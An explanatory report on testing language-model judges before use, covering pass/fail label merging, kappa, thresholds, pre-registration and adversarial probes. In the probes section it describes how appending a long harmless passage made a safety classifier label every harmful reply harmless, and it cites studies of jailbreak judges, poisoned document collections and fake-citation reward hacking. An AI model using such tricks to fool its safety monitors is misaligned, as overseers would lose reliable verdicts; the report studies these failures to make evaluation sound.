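# Validating language-model judges on adversarial probes: pass/fail verdicts, repeated votes and thresholds set in advance

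## What a language-model judge is and why it is tested before use

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that grades the output of another model. Developers also call it an LLM-as-a-judge or an autograder. The judge is the model together with a fixed prompt and fixed settings. Changing any of these creates a different judge with unmeasured error rates. To test a judge, people give it cases with known correct verdicts, count its mistakes, and use the count to decide whether to rely on it.

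Language-model judges are used because the alternatives are either narrow or expensive. A program can quickly and reproducibly check whether code passes its tests or whether an answer matches a given string, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that such checks reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. Human experts can handle those answers, but they are slow and expensive. In a RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of prompting a judge. In several cases, their best method matched a small pilot group of non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. They still urge benchmark developers to check any such grader against domain experts before deploying it.

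### What a judge receives and returns

According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a judge's prompt typically contains the user's query, one or more responses to it, the grading criteria, and sometimes context such as a reference answer. The criteria are often written as a rubric. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels, each with explicit criteria that a response must meet.

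The judge may score a single response (pointwise grading), pick the better of two (pairwise) or rank a whole set (listwise). A pass/fail verdict is the simplest pointwise grade. Reward models, which developers use to train other models, can produce the same kinds of judgment, but they learn their criteria from examples of human preferences and usually return a number without an explanation. A judge takes its criteria from the prompt, so its owner can read and edit them.

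*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes a judge used in a production system that turns plain-language questions into database queries. At the last stage, the judge receives a description of the database, the question, the query and the first ten rows the query returned. It answers with one of three labels: faithful, minor issue or unfaithful.

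### Where the verdicts go

Many benchmark scores are counts of a judge's verdicts. In safety evaluation, a judge may have to make harder decisions than whether an answer is right. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) lists whether a model followed an instruction, refused appropriately, complied with a policy or resisted a command hidden in a document. Companies run graded evaluations before shipping a product and when considering switching to a new model.

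Faulty verdicts can also affect a model's training data. The judge that Liu and colleagues describe screens examples that the company later uses to fine-tune its own systems. It was already in production when they first measured its agreement with human labels, which was barely above chance on a set with many contested cases. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends testing a judge, like any other measuring instrument, before using its verdicts to decide what a company releases or what a model learns from.

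### How a judge's errors become errors in the result

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. The judge fails one in ten right answers and passes three in ten wrong ones. It passes 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so the published score is 60%. A better model gets 90 right. The judge passes 81 of those and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, for a score of 84%. The judge's errors raise the weaker model's score by 10 points and lower the stronger model's by 6, so a true lead of 40 points appears as 24.

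Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these same error rates to show that the direction of the bias depends on the model under evaluation. This judge overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. A judge that passed everything would report 100% for every model. If *g* is the true share of good outputs, the expected score is:

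reported pass rate = *g* × (share of good outputs the judge passes) + (1 − *g*) × (share of bad outputs the judge passes)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and applies it to win rates, where a judge picks between two models' answers. Grading more outputs doesn't remove the error, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. But someone who knows the judge's two rates can correct the error. In the first example, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) recovers the true 0.50. Measuring those two rates requires testing the judge on cases with known answers.

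Real judges also make one kind of error more often than the other. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, human annotators re-graded 450 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 419, or 93%. Of the other 31, the judge had passed 22 that the annotators considered wrong and failed 9 that they considered right. The judge therefore passed 13 more answers than the annotators did, which made its score on that sample almost three percentage points higher than theirs.

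### Two meanings of "calibration"

People who check a judge this way often say they are calibrating it, but the word has another meaning that is easily confused with this one. Liu and colleagues define calibration as agreement with human labels.

The other meaning of calibration concerns confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls a predictor calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The paper's example is a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but as a judge it would get three verdicts in ten wrong, and its confidence would not show which three. Conversely, a judge that matches trusted labels on 95% of cases is miscalibrated if it reports complete certainty on all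 of them.

A judge's confidence matters when someone acts on it, for instance by sending uncertain cases to a person. A judge that returns only pass or fail reports no confidence level to check, so from here on "calibration" means agreement with trusted labels.

### Measuring agreement

Jarmak gives an example with 120 outputs, of which experts have labelled 40 as defective. The judge's verdicts fall into four cells, an arrangement that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

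| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly bad | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Truly good | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 44 | 76 | 120 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here (32 + 68) / 120, or 83%. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the judge fails, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes, here 68 of 80, or 85%. Some papers treat good outputs as the class to detect, which swaps the two names. Lee and colleagues do this, so their sensitivity is the specificity in the table above.

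Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that the two sets of labels would show by luck. The experts call one third of the outputs bad, and the judge fails 44 of 120, or about 37%. If the judge had handed out those 44 fails at random, it would still have matched the experts about 54% of the time:

expected agreement = (40/120 × 44/120) + (80/120 × 76/120) ≈ 0.54

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.83 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.63

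A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A constant judge, which gives every case the same verdict, is a useful baseline. If it passes all 120 outputs, its sensitivity and kappa are both zero, even though its accuracy is 67% and its specificity is 100%.

The mix of good and bad cases affects these statistics differently. Suppose the judge in the table grades 1,000 outputs, of which only 20 are bad, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It catches 16 of the bad outputs and wrongly fails 147 good ones. Its accuracy is 85%, compared with 98% for a judge that passes everything. Its kappa falls from 0.63 to about 0.14, although the judge hasn't changed. Jarmak therefore warns against comparing kappas from sets with different mixes and rejects a single kappa threshold for every use.

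Raw agreement is still the usual headline figure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, it found 85% raw agreement but a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when the two verdicts are equally common. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a designated winner, the gap averages about 10 points, which is probably a better guide to the effect of the chance correction alone.

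Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun but clearly favoured answers because of their position in the prompt. A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, so rerunning it can't replace comparing its verdicts with trusted labels.

### Where trusted labels come from

These statistics all depend on knowing which outputs are truly bad. That knowledge usually comes from human annotators, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate judges against human judgments on a representative sample. It helps if the question has a clear answer, and Anthropic describes a good test case as one where two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict.

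Annotators make mistakes, however, and these distort the judge's measured error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that sensitivity computed from imperfect human labels measures agreement with the annotator, which may differ from agreement with the truth. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are bad, and an annotator labels two of the bad ones good and four of the good ones bad. A flawless judge fails exactly the 20 bad outputs, but these include only 18 of the 22 that the annotator labeled bad, so its measured sensitivity is 82%. The same work shows how to correct for this if the annotator's error rates are known and if, given the truth, the annotator and the judge err independently. The second condition is hard to meet because difficult cases are likely to mislead both.

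A second annotator can at least reveal disagreement over the labels. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a judge to check references, and one person labelled the cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. The paper acknowledges that "blindness is not independence" and that the reliability of the labels cannot be measured with a single annotator. Even several experts who agree may share a reading of the rubric that another qualified group would reject, so Jarmak recommends keeping each rater's original label alongside the agreed one.

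Testers can also create cases whose labels are known in advance. They take a good output and introduce one defect, for example by changing a figure so that it no longer matches the source. The edit determines the correct verdict, so nobody has to grade the result. This works only if the original was good and the edit matters. Even an original written by an expert can be wrong. Liu and colleagues examined 106 questions from the finance part of BIRD, a public benchmark for database queries, and identified between 23 and 27 reference answers as probably faulty. For one question about a date in 1998, the expert had written a query that looked up a date in 1997.

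Some cases have no established answer. Reynolds wrote test items on whether a piece of text is a command or a quotation of one, and the expected verdicts are Reynolds's own provisional labels. People dispute the correct reading of such items, so a judge's "error" may only be a different reading.

### The order of the work

There is no single established procedure for validating a judge. The practices come from many separate studies, mostly of 2026, but they fit together in a natural order:

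1. Define the verdict. Many judges assign fine labels, such as supported, partly supported and unsupported. A rule called the binary collapse settles which of them count as a pass and which as a fail.
2. Build the probes, which are test cases with a known correct verdict. A random sample from the stream of 1,000 outputs above would contain about two bad ones per hundred, so testers usually have to seek out or make the bad cases. Some probes should be adversarial, meaning that they tempt the judge into a wrong verdict, because judges that cope with ordinary outputs can fail on these. The probes must also be held-out: nobody has seen or used them while choosing the judge's prompt and settings.
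3. Fix the voting rule. A judge can change its verdict on the same case even at temperature zero, the setting that asks a model to choose its most probable next token at every step. Testers decide whether one call is enough or whether to take the majority of several, known as a self-consistency vote.
4. Set the threshold. One statistic, the decision metric, settles whether the judge is acceptable, and the pass threshold is the value it must reach. Any other statistics are diagnostic metrics, which help to explain the errors.
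5. Register the plan. A pre-registration is a dated, unchangeable record of the hypotheses, thresholds and analysis, made before anyone sees the results.
6. Run the judge once on the held-out probes, with whatever repeated calls the voting rule requires. If testers look at the errors, adjust the prompt and try again on the same probes, those probes are no longer held-out.
7. Accept the judge if it reaches the threshold. If it falls short, repair or replace it, and test the new version on fresh probes.

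## Merging fine labels into a pass or fail verdict

Testers merge fine labels into a pass or a fail because whoever acts on a judge's verdict usually has only two options, such as releasing an answer or holding it back. The choice of merging rule can change a judge's measured accuracy by 15 points, even though the judge and its fine labels stay the same.

### One judge, two cuts

A binary collapse is a function *c* that sends each of K labels to either pass or fail. Testers apply it to the correct label of each probe and to the judge's label, then compare the results:

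fine accuracy = share of probes where judge's label = correct label

binary accuracy = share of probes where *c*(judge's label) = *c*(correct label)

If the labels run from best to worst, the natural rule is to place a cutoff between two adjacent labels and pass everything on the better side. With K labels, there are K − 1 possible cutoffs.

Take an invented judge that labels outputs SAFE, MINOR or SEVERE according to the harm they could do. These are its results on 100 probes:

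| Correct label | Judged SAFE | Judged MINOR | Judged SEVERE | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAFE | 38 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| MINOR | 4 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| SEVERE | 1 | 9 | 20 | 30 |

The judge gives the correct fine label on 38 + 14 + 20 = 72 probes. If MINOR counts as a fail, the 12 MINOR outputs it called SEVERE and the 9 SEVERE outputs it called MINOR also get the correct verdict, because both labels mean fail. This raises accuracy from 72% to 93%. If MINOR counts as a pass, only the six mix-ups between SAFE and MINOR become correct, and accuracy is 78%.

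| | Three labels | MINOR fails | MINOR passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 72% | 93% | 78% |
| Accuracy of the best constant judge | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | | 55/60 = 92% | 20/30 = 67% |
| Specificity | | 38/40 = 95% | 58/70 = 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

A tester who requires 90% accuracy would accept this judge under the first cut and reject it under the second. Both results are correct because the two cuts measure different abilities. The judge is good at telling harmless outputs from harmful ones but poor at picking out severe harm, and under the second cut it passes a third of the SEVERE outputs.

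### Why merging can't lower accuracy

When the judge's label equals the correct label, *c* gives the same result for both. Every probe that was right before merging is therefore still right afterwards. A wrong label may become a correct verdict, if it falls on the same side of the cut as the correct one, but the reverse can't happen. So:

binary accuracy = fine accuracy + share of probes with a wrong label on the right side of the cut

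Merging the labels made the task easier, so the rise from 72% to 93% doesn't show that the judge improved. A judge that always gives the same label can score at most 40% on three labels, but 70% when MINOR counts as a pass. The real judge's lead over it therefore shrinks from 32 points to 23.

*Architecture Matters* (2026) compares systems that answer questions from a document collection into which an attacker has planted false text. Its judge matched human labels on 86.5% of 384 responses with seven categories, and on 88.0% when those were merged into five. The difference is about six responses on which the judge got the substance right but the degree of certainty wrong. Someone who saw the two figures in separate papers might think the second came from a better judge, although both came from the same one.

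The guarantee holds only if testers apply the same function to both sets of labels. A cautious tester might count truly MINOR outputs as acceptable but hold back everything the judge labels MINOR, in case it is worse. In the example, this policy holds back 29 of the 30 SEVERE outputs but also 28 acceptable ones, so its accuracy is 71%, one percentage point below the fine accuracy.

### Why kappa has no such guarantee

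Merging labels raises observed agreement (accuracy), but it also raises the agreement expected by chance, which kappa subtracts. In the example, expected agreement rises from 34% with three labels to 57% when MINOR counts as a pass. Observed agreement rises by only six points, so kappa falls from 0.57 to 0.49.

Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that this is the normal situation. In almost any table with three or more labels, merging some pair of labels raises kappa and merging some other pair lowers it. Which way it goes depends on how often the raters confuse the two labels, compared with how often they would do so by chance. Merging labels *i* and *j* raises kappa exactly when

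(observed confusions of *i* and *j*) / (confusions of *i* and *j* expected by chance) > (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The right-hand side is the same ratio for all the labels together, here 0.28 / 0.657 = 0.43. For MINOR and SEVERE the left-hand side is 0.21 / 0.171 = 1.23, so merging them raises kappa. For SAFE and MINOR it is 0.06 / 0.229 = 0.26, so merging them lowers kappa. The proof is that the overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for the separate pairs, so unless all the pairs have the same ratio, at least one lies above the average and another below.

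Accuracy and kappa can rank the possible mergers in opposite orders. Warrens uses a table from the 1960 paper that introduced kappa, in which each parent in 200 pairs chose one of three personality types for their oldest child. The two parents agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The three possible mergers raise agreement to 82%, 80% and 78%, with kappas of 0.31, 0.52 and 0.56. The merger with the highest agreement has the lowest kappa because it leaves one very large category and one small one.

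With more labels, merging can produce a wider range of kappas. Warrens starts with a five-category table of the occupations of 3,500 British fathers and sons, which has a kappa of 0.18. One series of mergers down to two categories raises kappa to 0.41, and another lowers it to −0.28. Warrens doubts that statistics alone are a sound basis for merging, since the new categories may be more reliable but make little sense.

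### Where to put the cut

It is safer to base the cutoff between pass and fail on what happens to an output after the verdict. MINOR counts as a fail if people would send the output back for correction, and as a pass if they would release it with a note. The choice also depends on how serious each error is, because counting MINOR as a fail catches more harm but holds back more acceptable work.

The middle label needs the most thought because it is often the most informative. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judges that label an answer supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference text. An answer that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. Two of the paper's three datasets pair each complete answer with one containing only the first half of the material. If "partially supported" counts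 as a pass, every answer in those two datasets passes, and a judge that always answers "pass" scores 100%. If it counts as a fail, the same answers test whether the judge notices omissions.

A "cannot tell" label raises a different problem, because it describes the judge's evidence and not the quality of the output. A judge of references might need a label such as UNVERIFIABLE for a source it can't open. Suppose a judge answers "cannot tell" on 20 of 100 probes and gets 76 of the other 80 right. Testers can treat the 20 in at least three ways:

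- If they leave them out, accuracy is 76/80, or 95%.
- If they count each one as a fail, and 12 of the 20 outputs are truly bad, accuracy is 88/100.
- If they count each one as an error, accuracy is 76%.

Leaving out "cannot tell" verdicts favors a judge that skips hard cases, so the 95% figure means little unless the share of unanswered probes is reported with it. The figure is reasonable if a person will review those cases in use. Otherwise, the label has to follow the system's default. "Cannot tell" becomes a fail if the system blocks anything it can't verify, and a pass if the system releases it.

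### The case for deciding on binary accuracy

The main argument for using binary accuracy as the decision metric is that it measures the decision someone will make. If MINOR and SEVERE outputs both go back for correction, confusing them does little harm and shouldn't disqualify a judge.

Judges also tend to agree with people more often when the labels are coarser. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models hold a position under attack or give it up. Its judge matched human labels reasonably well when the only options were holding and giving up, and less well when partial capitulation was a third option. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had judges and people grade research reports against expert-written criteria. Agreement was about 20 points higher with two possible grades per criterion than with three, partly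 because two grades leave fewer ways to disagree.

These results mostly concern agreement between a judge and a person. Merging labels helps when the boundary people find unclear lies within one of the two groups, but not when it separates them. On the 30 items that two annotators of *Beyond Social Pressure* both labelled, their kappa for the binary distinction was only 0.395, about the same as the judge's kappa with each of them.

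*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small pilot on what models do when their documents cover only part of a question. Both the judge and the author could easily tell whether a model had answered a part of the question, but both had trouble telling a faithful answer from one that slightly strengthened the source's claim. In the last round of checks, one judge agreed with the author on 20 of 30 parts and a stronger judge on 22. A tester who only needs to know whether the model answered can avoid this difficulty by merging the two kinds of answer, but one who wants to catch exaggeration still needs to tell them apart.

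A third argument for merging is that fine labels leave too few responses in each category. A table comparing human and judge labels has nine cells with three labels and 49 with seven, and in a small set of probes most of those cells will be nearly empty. Even the 384 responses in *Architecture Matters* included only 13 that humans labelled uncertain but correct and 3 that they labelled uncertain and incorrect. The judge identified 2 of the 13 and 2 of the 3, but three cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Merging places these two groups in categories of 223 and 60 responses.

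### The case against

A binary score gives equal weight to all errors on the same side of the pass/fail cut. When MINOR counts as a fail, the judge in the example wrongly passes five outputs, four of them MINOR and one SEVERE. A judge that wrongly passed five SEVERE outputs and no MINOR ones would also score 93%, though most people would consider it far more dangerous. The score also doesn't reflect how poorly the judge grades severity. The judge assigns the right degree of harm to 34 (62%) of the 55 harmful outputs it correctly fails.

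Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly wrongful passes or wrongful fails. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with different prompts and amounts of reasoning. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the design of the judge rarely affected it much. The share of errors that were wrongful passes varied far more, falling by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and differing by up to 56.1 points between models. Accuracy was high partly because the judges' own verdict was counted as correct on the 553 answers where at least 90% of the designs agreed. This doesn't explain the shifts in leniency, which sensitivity and specificity would show.

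Merging also discards information, but a finer scale isn't always better. In the same study, judges that rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences came closer to human ratings on scales of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 than on two seven-point scales. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that three-point scales gave the weakest correlation with human labels for sentiment, but that agreement on political leaning declined as the scale grew from 3 points to 21. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges matched people best on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on 0 to 10. These studies changed the scale in the prompt, which creates a different judge each time. They help testers decide how many labels to request, which is a separate choice from how to merge them. Asking for fine labels and merging them afterwards at least keeps the detail for diagnosis.

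The most serious objection is that a tester can choose the cut after seeing the results. In the example, a tester who wants the judge to pass could count MINOR as a fail and claim that this was always the plan. More labels give the tester more cuts to choose from. If the labels have no natural order, there are 2^K − 2 ways to divide K of them into a pass group and a fail group, which is 6 for three labels and 126 for seven.

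The choice of cut can also change which of two judges scores higher. A second judge that scored 85% under either cut would score lower than the judge in the example if MINOR counts as a fail, but higher if MINOR counts as a pass.

Despite these objections, testers can use binary accuracy as the decision metric, provided that they record the cut before they see any results and publish the full table of fine labels as a diagnostic. If the size of each error matters too much for a binary metric, they can use a weighted kappa, which penalises larger errors more than smaller ones. The usual quadratic weights penalise calling a SEVERE output SAFE four times as heavily as calling it MINOR. The judge in the example scores 0.78 with these weights but 0.57 on ordinary three-label kappa, because only one of its 28 errors skips a level. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler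 form of partial credit. Its judges score an AI agent's tool calls as 0, 0.5 or 1, and lose credit in proportion to how far their score is from the one a program calculates.

### GANDR: a useful flag with unreliable labels

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering legal questions. One agent drafts an answer and attaches a citation to each claim. A second agent, which isn't given the first one's reasoning, compares each claim with the passage it cites and labels the claim SUPPORTED, PARTIAL, UNSUPPORTED or MISCITED (citing the wrong rule).

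To test these labels, Qian and colleagues drew 148 claims, 37 for each of the four labels the audit had assigned. Two law-trained annotators labelled them independently without seeing the audit's verdicts. The annotators applied the labels consistently, choosing the same one for 131 claims (kappa 0.85), and those 131 became the reference. The audit's labels matched the reference on only 45.8% of these claims (kappa 0.275). The audit had labelled 35 of them MISCITED, and the annotators agreed with that label for only 15.

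The results are much better if PARTIAL, UNSUPPORTED and MISCITED merge into one verdict, "needs attention". The audit then has a precision of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the claims it flags deserve it, and a recall of 0.88, meaning that it flags 88% of the claims that deserve it. Recall is another name for sensitivity. Only one set of counts fits these rates:

| | Audit flags it | Audit accepts it | Total |
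|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Needs attention | 77 | 11 | 88 |
| Supported | 19 | 24 | 43 |
| Total | 96 | 35 | 131 |

Binary accuracy is 77%, and kappa rises to about 0.45. Qian and colleagues conclude that the audit is "a reliable flag carrying an advisory label". The evidence clearly supports treating the label as advisory, but it is weaker support for calling the flag reliable. Two thirds of the reference claims need attention, so a judge that flagged every claim would have a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.80. The audit's F1 score is 0.84. The audit also flags 19 of the 43 well-supported claims, a specificity of only 56%.

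The equal quota for each label also affects recall, because it means the audit accepts only about a quarter of the sampled claims. Suppose it accepts 70 of every 100 claims in ordinary use. At the sample's rates, 22 of those 70 claims and 24 of the 30 it flags would need attention, so recall would be 24/46, or about 52%. The true figure depends on how often the audit uses each label in practice.

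Qian and colleagues mention other limits. The annotators were collaborators on the project, and they labelled only claims that the audit had already separated out, so the test could not detect claims the audit had missed. The reference also excludes the 17 claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably among the hardest.

### Cutting a numerical score

A separate judge in the same study grades whole answers from 1 to 5, and an answer needs at least a 4 to count as correct. A 5 means the right conclusion with sound reasoning and correct citations, and a 4 allows minor gaps or one weak citation. An answer with the right conclusion but notable reasoning errors gets a 3 and fails.

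The same two annotators graded 120 answers without seeing the judge's scores. The judge had given nine of the answers a 4, and both annotators gave all nine a 5. Both scores pass, so the disagreement didn't change any verdicts. Treating 4 and 5 as one grade raises the judge's exact agreement with the annotators across the 120 answers from about 78% to 86%. If the pass mark had been 5, the judge would have wrongly failed all nine.

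The pass/fail cutoff in this study is therefore well placed, but the sample provides little evidence about the answers closest to it. The judge gave only 15 of the 120 answers a 3 or a 4, and each annotator agreed with just three of the judge's six 3s. Most of the other answers got a 1 or a 5, where a judge is least likely to give the wrong verdict.

Qian and colleagues took their pass mark from the wording of the grades. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) instead fitted theirs to human labels in *ObjexMT*, which tested whether models can work out what an attacker wants from a long conversation that disguises the request. A judge compared each model's guess with the true objective and returned a similarity score between 0 and 1. Two experts sorted 300 guesses into exact, high, moderate and low matches, and Kim and colleagues counted exact and high matches as correct. They then tried every pass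 mark from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 and kept 0.66, which gave the highest F1 score.

At that cutoff, the judge had an F1 of 0.891, with a precision of 0.824 and a recall of 0.970. Correct guesses are the positive class here, so this recall is what this report calls specificity. The judge accepts nearly every correct guess, but about 18% of the guesses it accepts are wrong. This suggests that it overstates the accuracy of the models it grades, at least on material similar to those 300 guesses.

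Kim and colleagues then froze the threshold and applied it to all six models on 2,817 conversations each, so they could not adjust it to favour one model. The 0.891 is still a biased estimate, because they chose 0.66 for doing best on those 300 guesses, and some of its advantage may be luck that won't carry over to others. Jarmak recommends choosing a threshold on one set of cases and reporting its error rates on another. Kim and colleagues could have chosen theirs on half of the 300 labelled guesses and tested it on the rest.

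### When the fine labels must decide

Binary accuracy is the wrong decision metric when the published result depends on the fine labels. If a paper reports how often each kind of failure occurs, its judge needs to distinguish between those kinds, and high binary accuracy doesn't show that it can.

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, disabled small components of language models and used a language-model judge to classify the resulting errors as loss of coherence, failure to retrieve information, or "other". One author labelled 50 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 39 (78%, kappa 0.63). The paper's argument depends only on the distinction between the first two labels, where the author and the judge agreed in 37 of 40 cases (92.5%).

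This second figure, 92.5%, leaves out the ten cases that either the judge or the author labelled "other", eight of which they disagreed on. Merging "other" into either failure to retrieve or loss of coherence would have kept all 50 cases, with agreement on 43 of them, or 86%. Dropping the class is defensible here, because the judge used "other" for less than 3% of the failures in almost every condition of the full experiment. But the 92.5% applies only to cases that neither labelled "other", and a reader who sees only the judge's labels can't tell which cases those are.

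Good average agreement can hide a label that doesn't work at all. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely, and its judge sorted 30,000 outputs into six categories. A second judging pass over 600 outputs agreed with the first on 71.3% overall and on 90.3% of those with no failure. Agreement was 0% for errors that start small and spread through the reasoning, and 7.7% for needless extra work after a correct answer. Two people had applied the same categories with a kappa of 0.91, so the definitions were probably clear enough. The paper marks its results for those two categories as less certain.

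A human check can also confirm the coarse split and overturn the fine one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how much a model's written reasoning affects its answers, used a judge with three labels, A, B and C. Annotators confirmed the split between C and the other two, but they relabelled most of the judge's B cases as A, including all 31 they checked from the group where the judge used B most often. The judge is usable for a claim about how often C occurs, but the paper treats its measured association for the difference between A and B as an upper bound.

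## Building held-out adversarial probes

Once testers have decided which labels count as a pass, they need to try the judge on adversarial cases as well as ordinary outputs. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open model that labels chatbot replies as harmful or harmless. It labelled 93 of 100 replies correctly. When they added a long harmless passage to the end of each reply, it labelled all 50 harmful replies as harmless.

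### Listing the errors that matter

Testers first list the judge's errors that would change their conclusion. Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two models writes more accurate summaries of medical reports, and one model's summaries are twice as long. A judge that favours length could reverse the result. A judge that misses a wrong dose could let through an error that hurts someone, and one that rejects plain language could disqualify the better model. Each error needs its own group of probes, whose size depends on the pass threshold.

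The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) studied four judges of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge counts as successful. Gao took 596 replies from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and used the majority label of three human annotators as the truth. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for this task, and the other three were small general chat models with a grading prompt.

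| | Sensitivity | Precision | Share of replies it calls harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |
| Human majority | | | 45% |

The last column can be calculated from Gao's other figures. The same replies would give a success rate of 53% with one judge and 3% with another. The comparison favours the classifier, because HarmBench's developers built this set of replies to validate that classifier. Gao also didn't tune the prompts for the chat models, so better wording might have raised those models' sensitivity.

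### The simplest check

The easiest probes to make are altered copies of a correct answer. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, tested how well models predict what a person did in a given situation. Judges compared each prediction with a passage from the person's autobiography and scored it from 1 to 5. To check the judges, Gulaya gave them four versions of the passage itself: an exact copy, a paraphrase, the first sentence alone, and the whole passage followed by generic padding. The first, second and fourth deserve a 5 or close to it, and the third deserves less. These were the average scores:

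| Judge | Exact copy | Paraphrase | First sentence | Padded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 3.80 | 5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.05 | 3.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 4.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.00 | 4.70 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.15 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 1.20 |

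Three of these judges gave the complete answer with padding a lower score than its first sentence alone, contrary to the common worry that judges reward length. Gulaya left the two Gemini judges out of the main panel, partly because of these results, but kept GPT-4o, reasoning that a penalty for padding would make the study's main finding look weaker.

This check takes very little work and can expose a badly broken judge. But none of the four inputs is a wrong answer, so a judge that always gave a 5 would fail only on the first sentence. Testers need to add wrong answers that look as much like the right ones as possible.

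### Pairing each case with its opposite

A paired probe consists of two nearly identical cases with opposite correct verdicts. For example, if a report says a trial enrolled 480 patients, one summary gives 480 and the other 840. The summaries have the same length, tone and layout, so a judge that relies on those features will give both the same verdict. Such a judge gets half of the individual verdicts right, but it scores zero if a pair counts only when both verdicts are correct.

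In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) made such pairs from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. For each of 500 conversations, they picked one criterion and had a small model write one reply that met it and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs. In the other pairs it got at most one of the two verdicts right, so its accuracy on individual replies was at most 69%, a figure that on its own might make the judge seem mediocre but usable.

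The researchers also reversed the criterion and left the reply unchanged. This should again have reversed the verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of replies from one model and 32.2% from another. Some of these failures may be due to faulty pairs, since a 7-billion-parameter model wrote both the replies and the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them only qualitatively. The judge is also small and dates from 2024, so larger current models may do much better.

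Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, use the word "probe" for a different kind of change to the instructions. They keep the text fixed and ask the judge to give one attribute, such as length or coverage, more or less weight than it normally would. In one example, a news summary scored 6 with the usual prompt, 5 when the prompt put more weight on coverage and 7 when it put less. Neither new score is correct or incorrect. The changes are inputs to a formula, which Yamamoto and Kuroki fit to human scores:

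corrected score = usual score − sum of (coefficient × change in score) over all the probes

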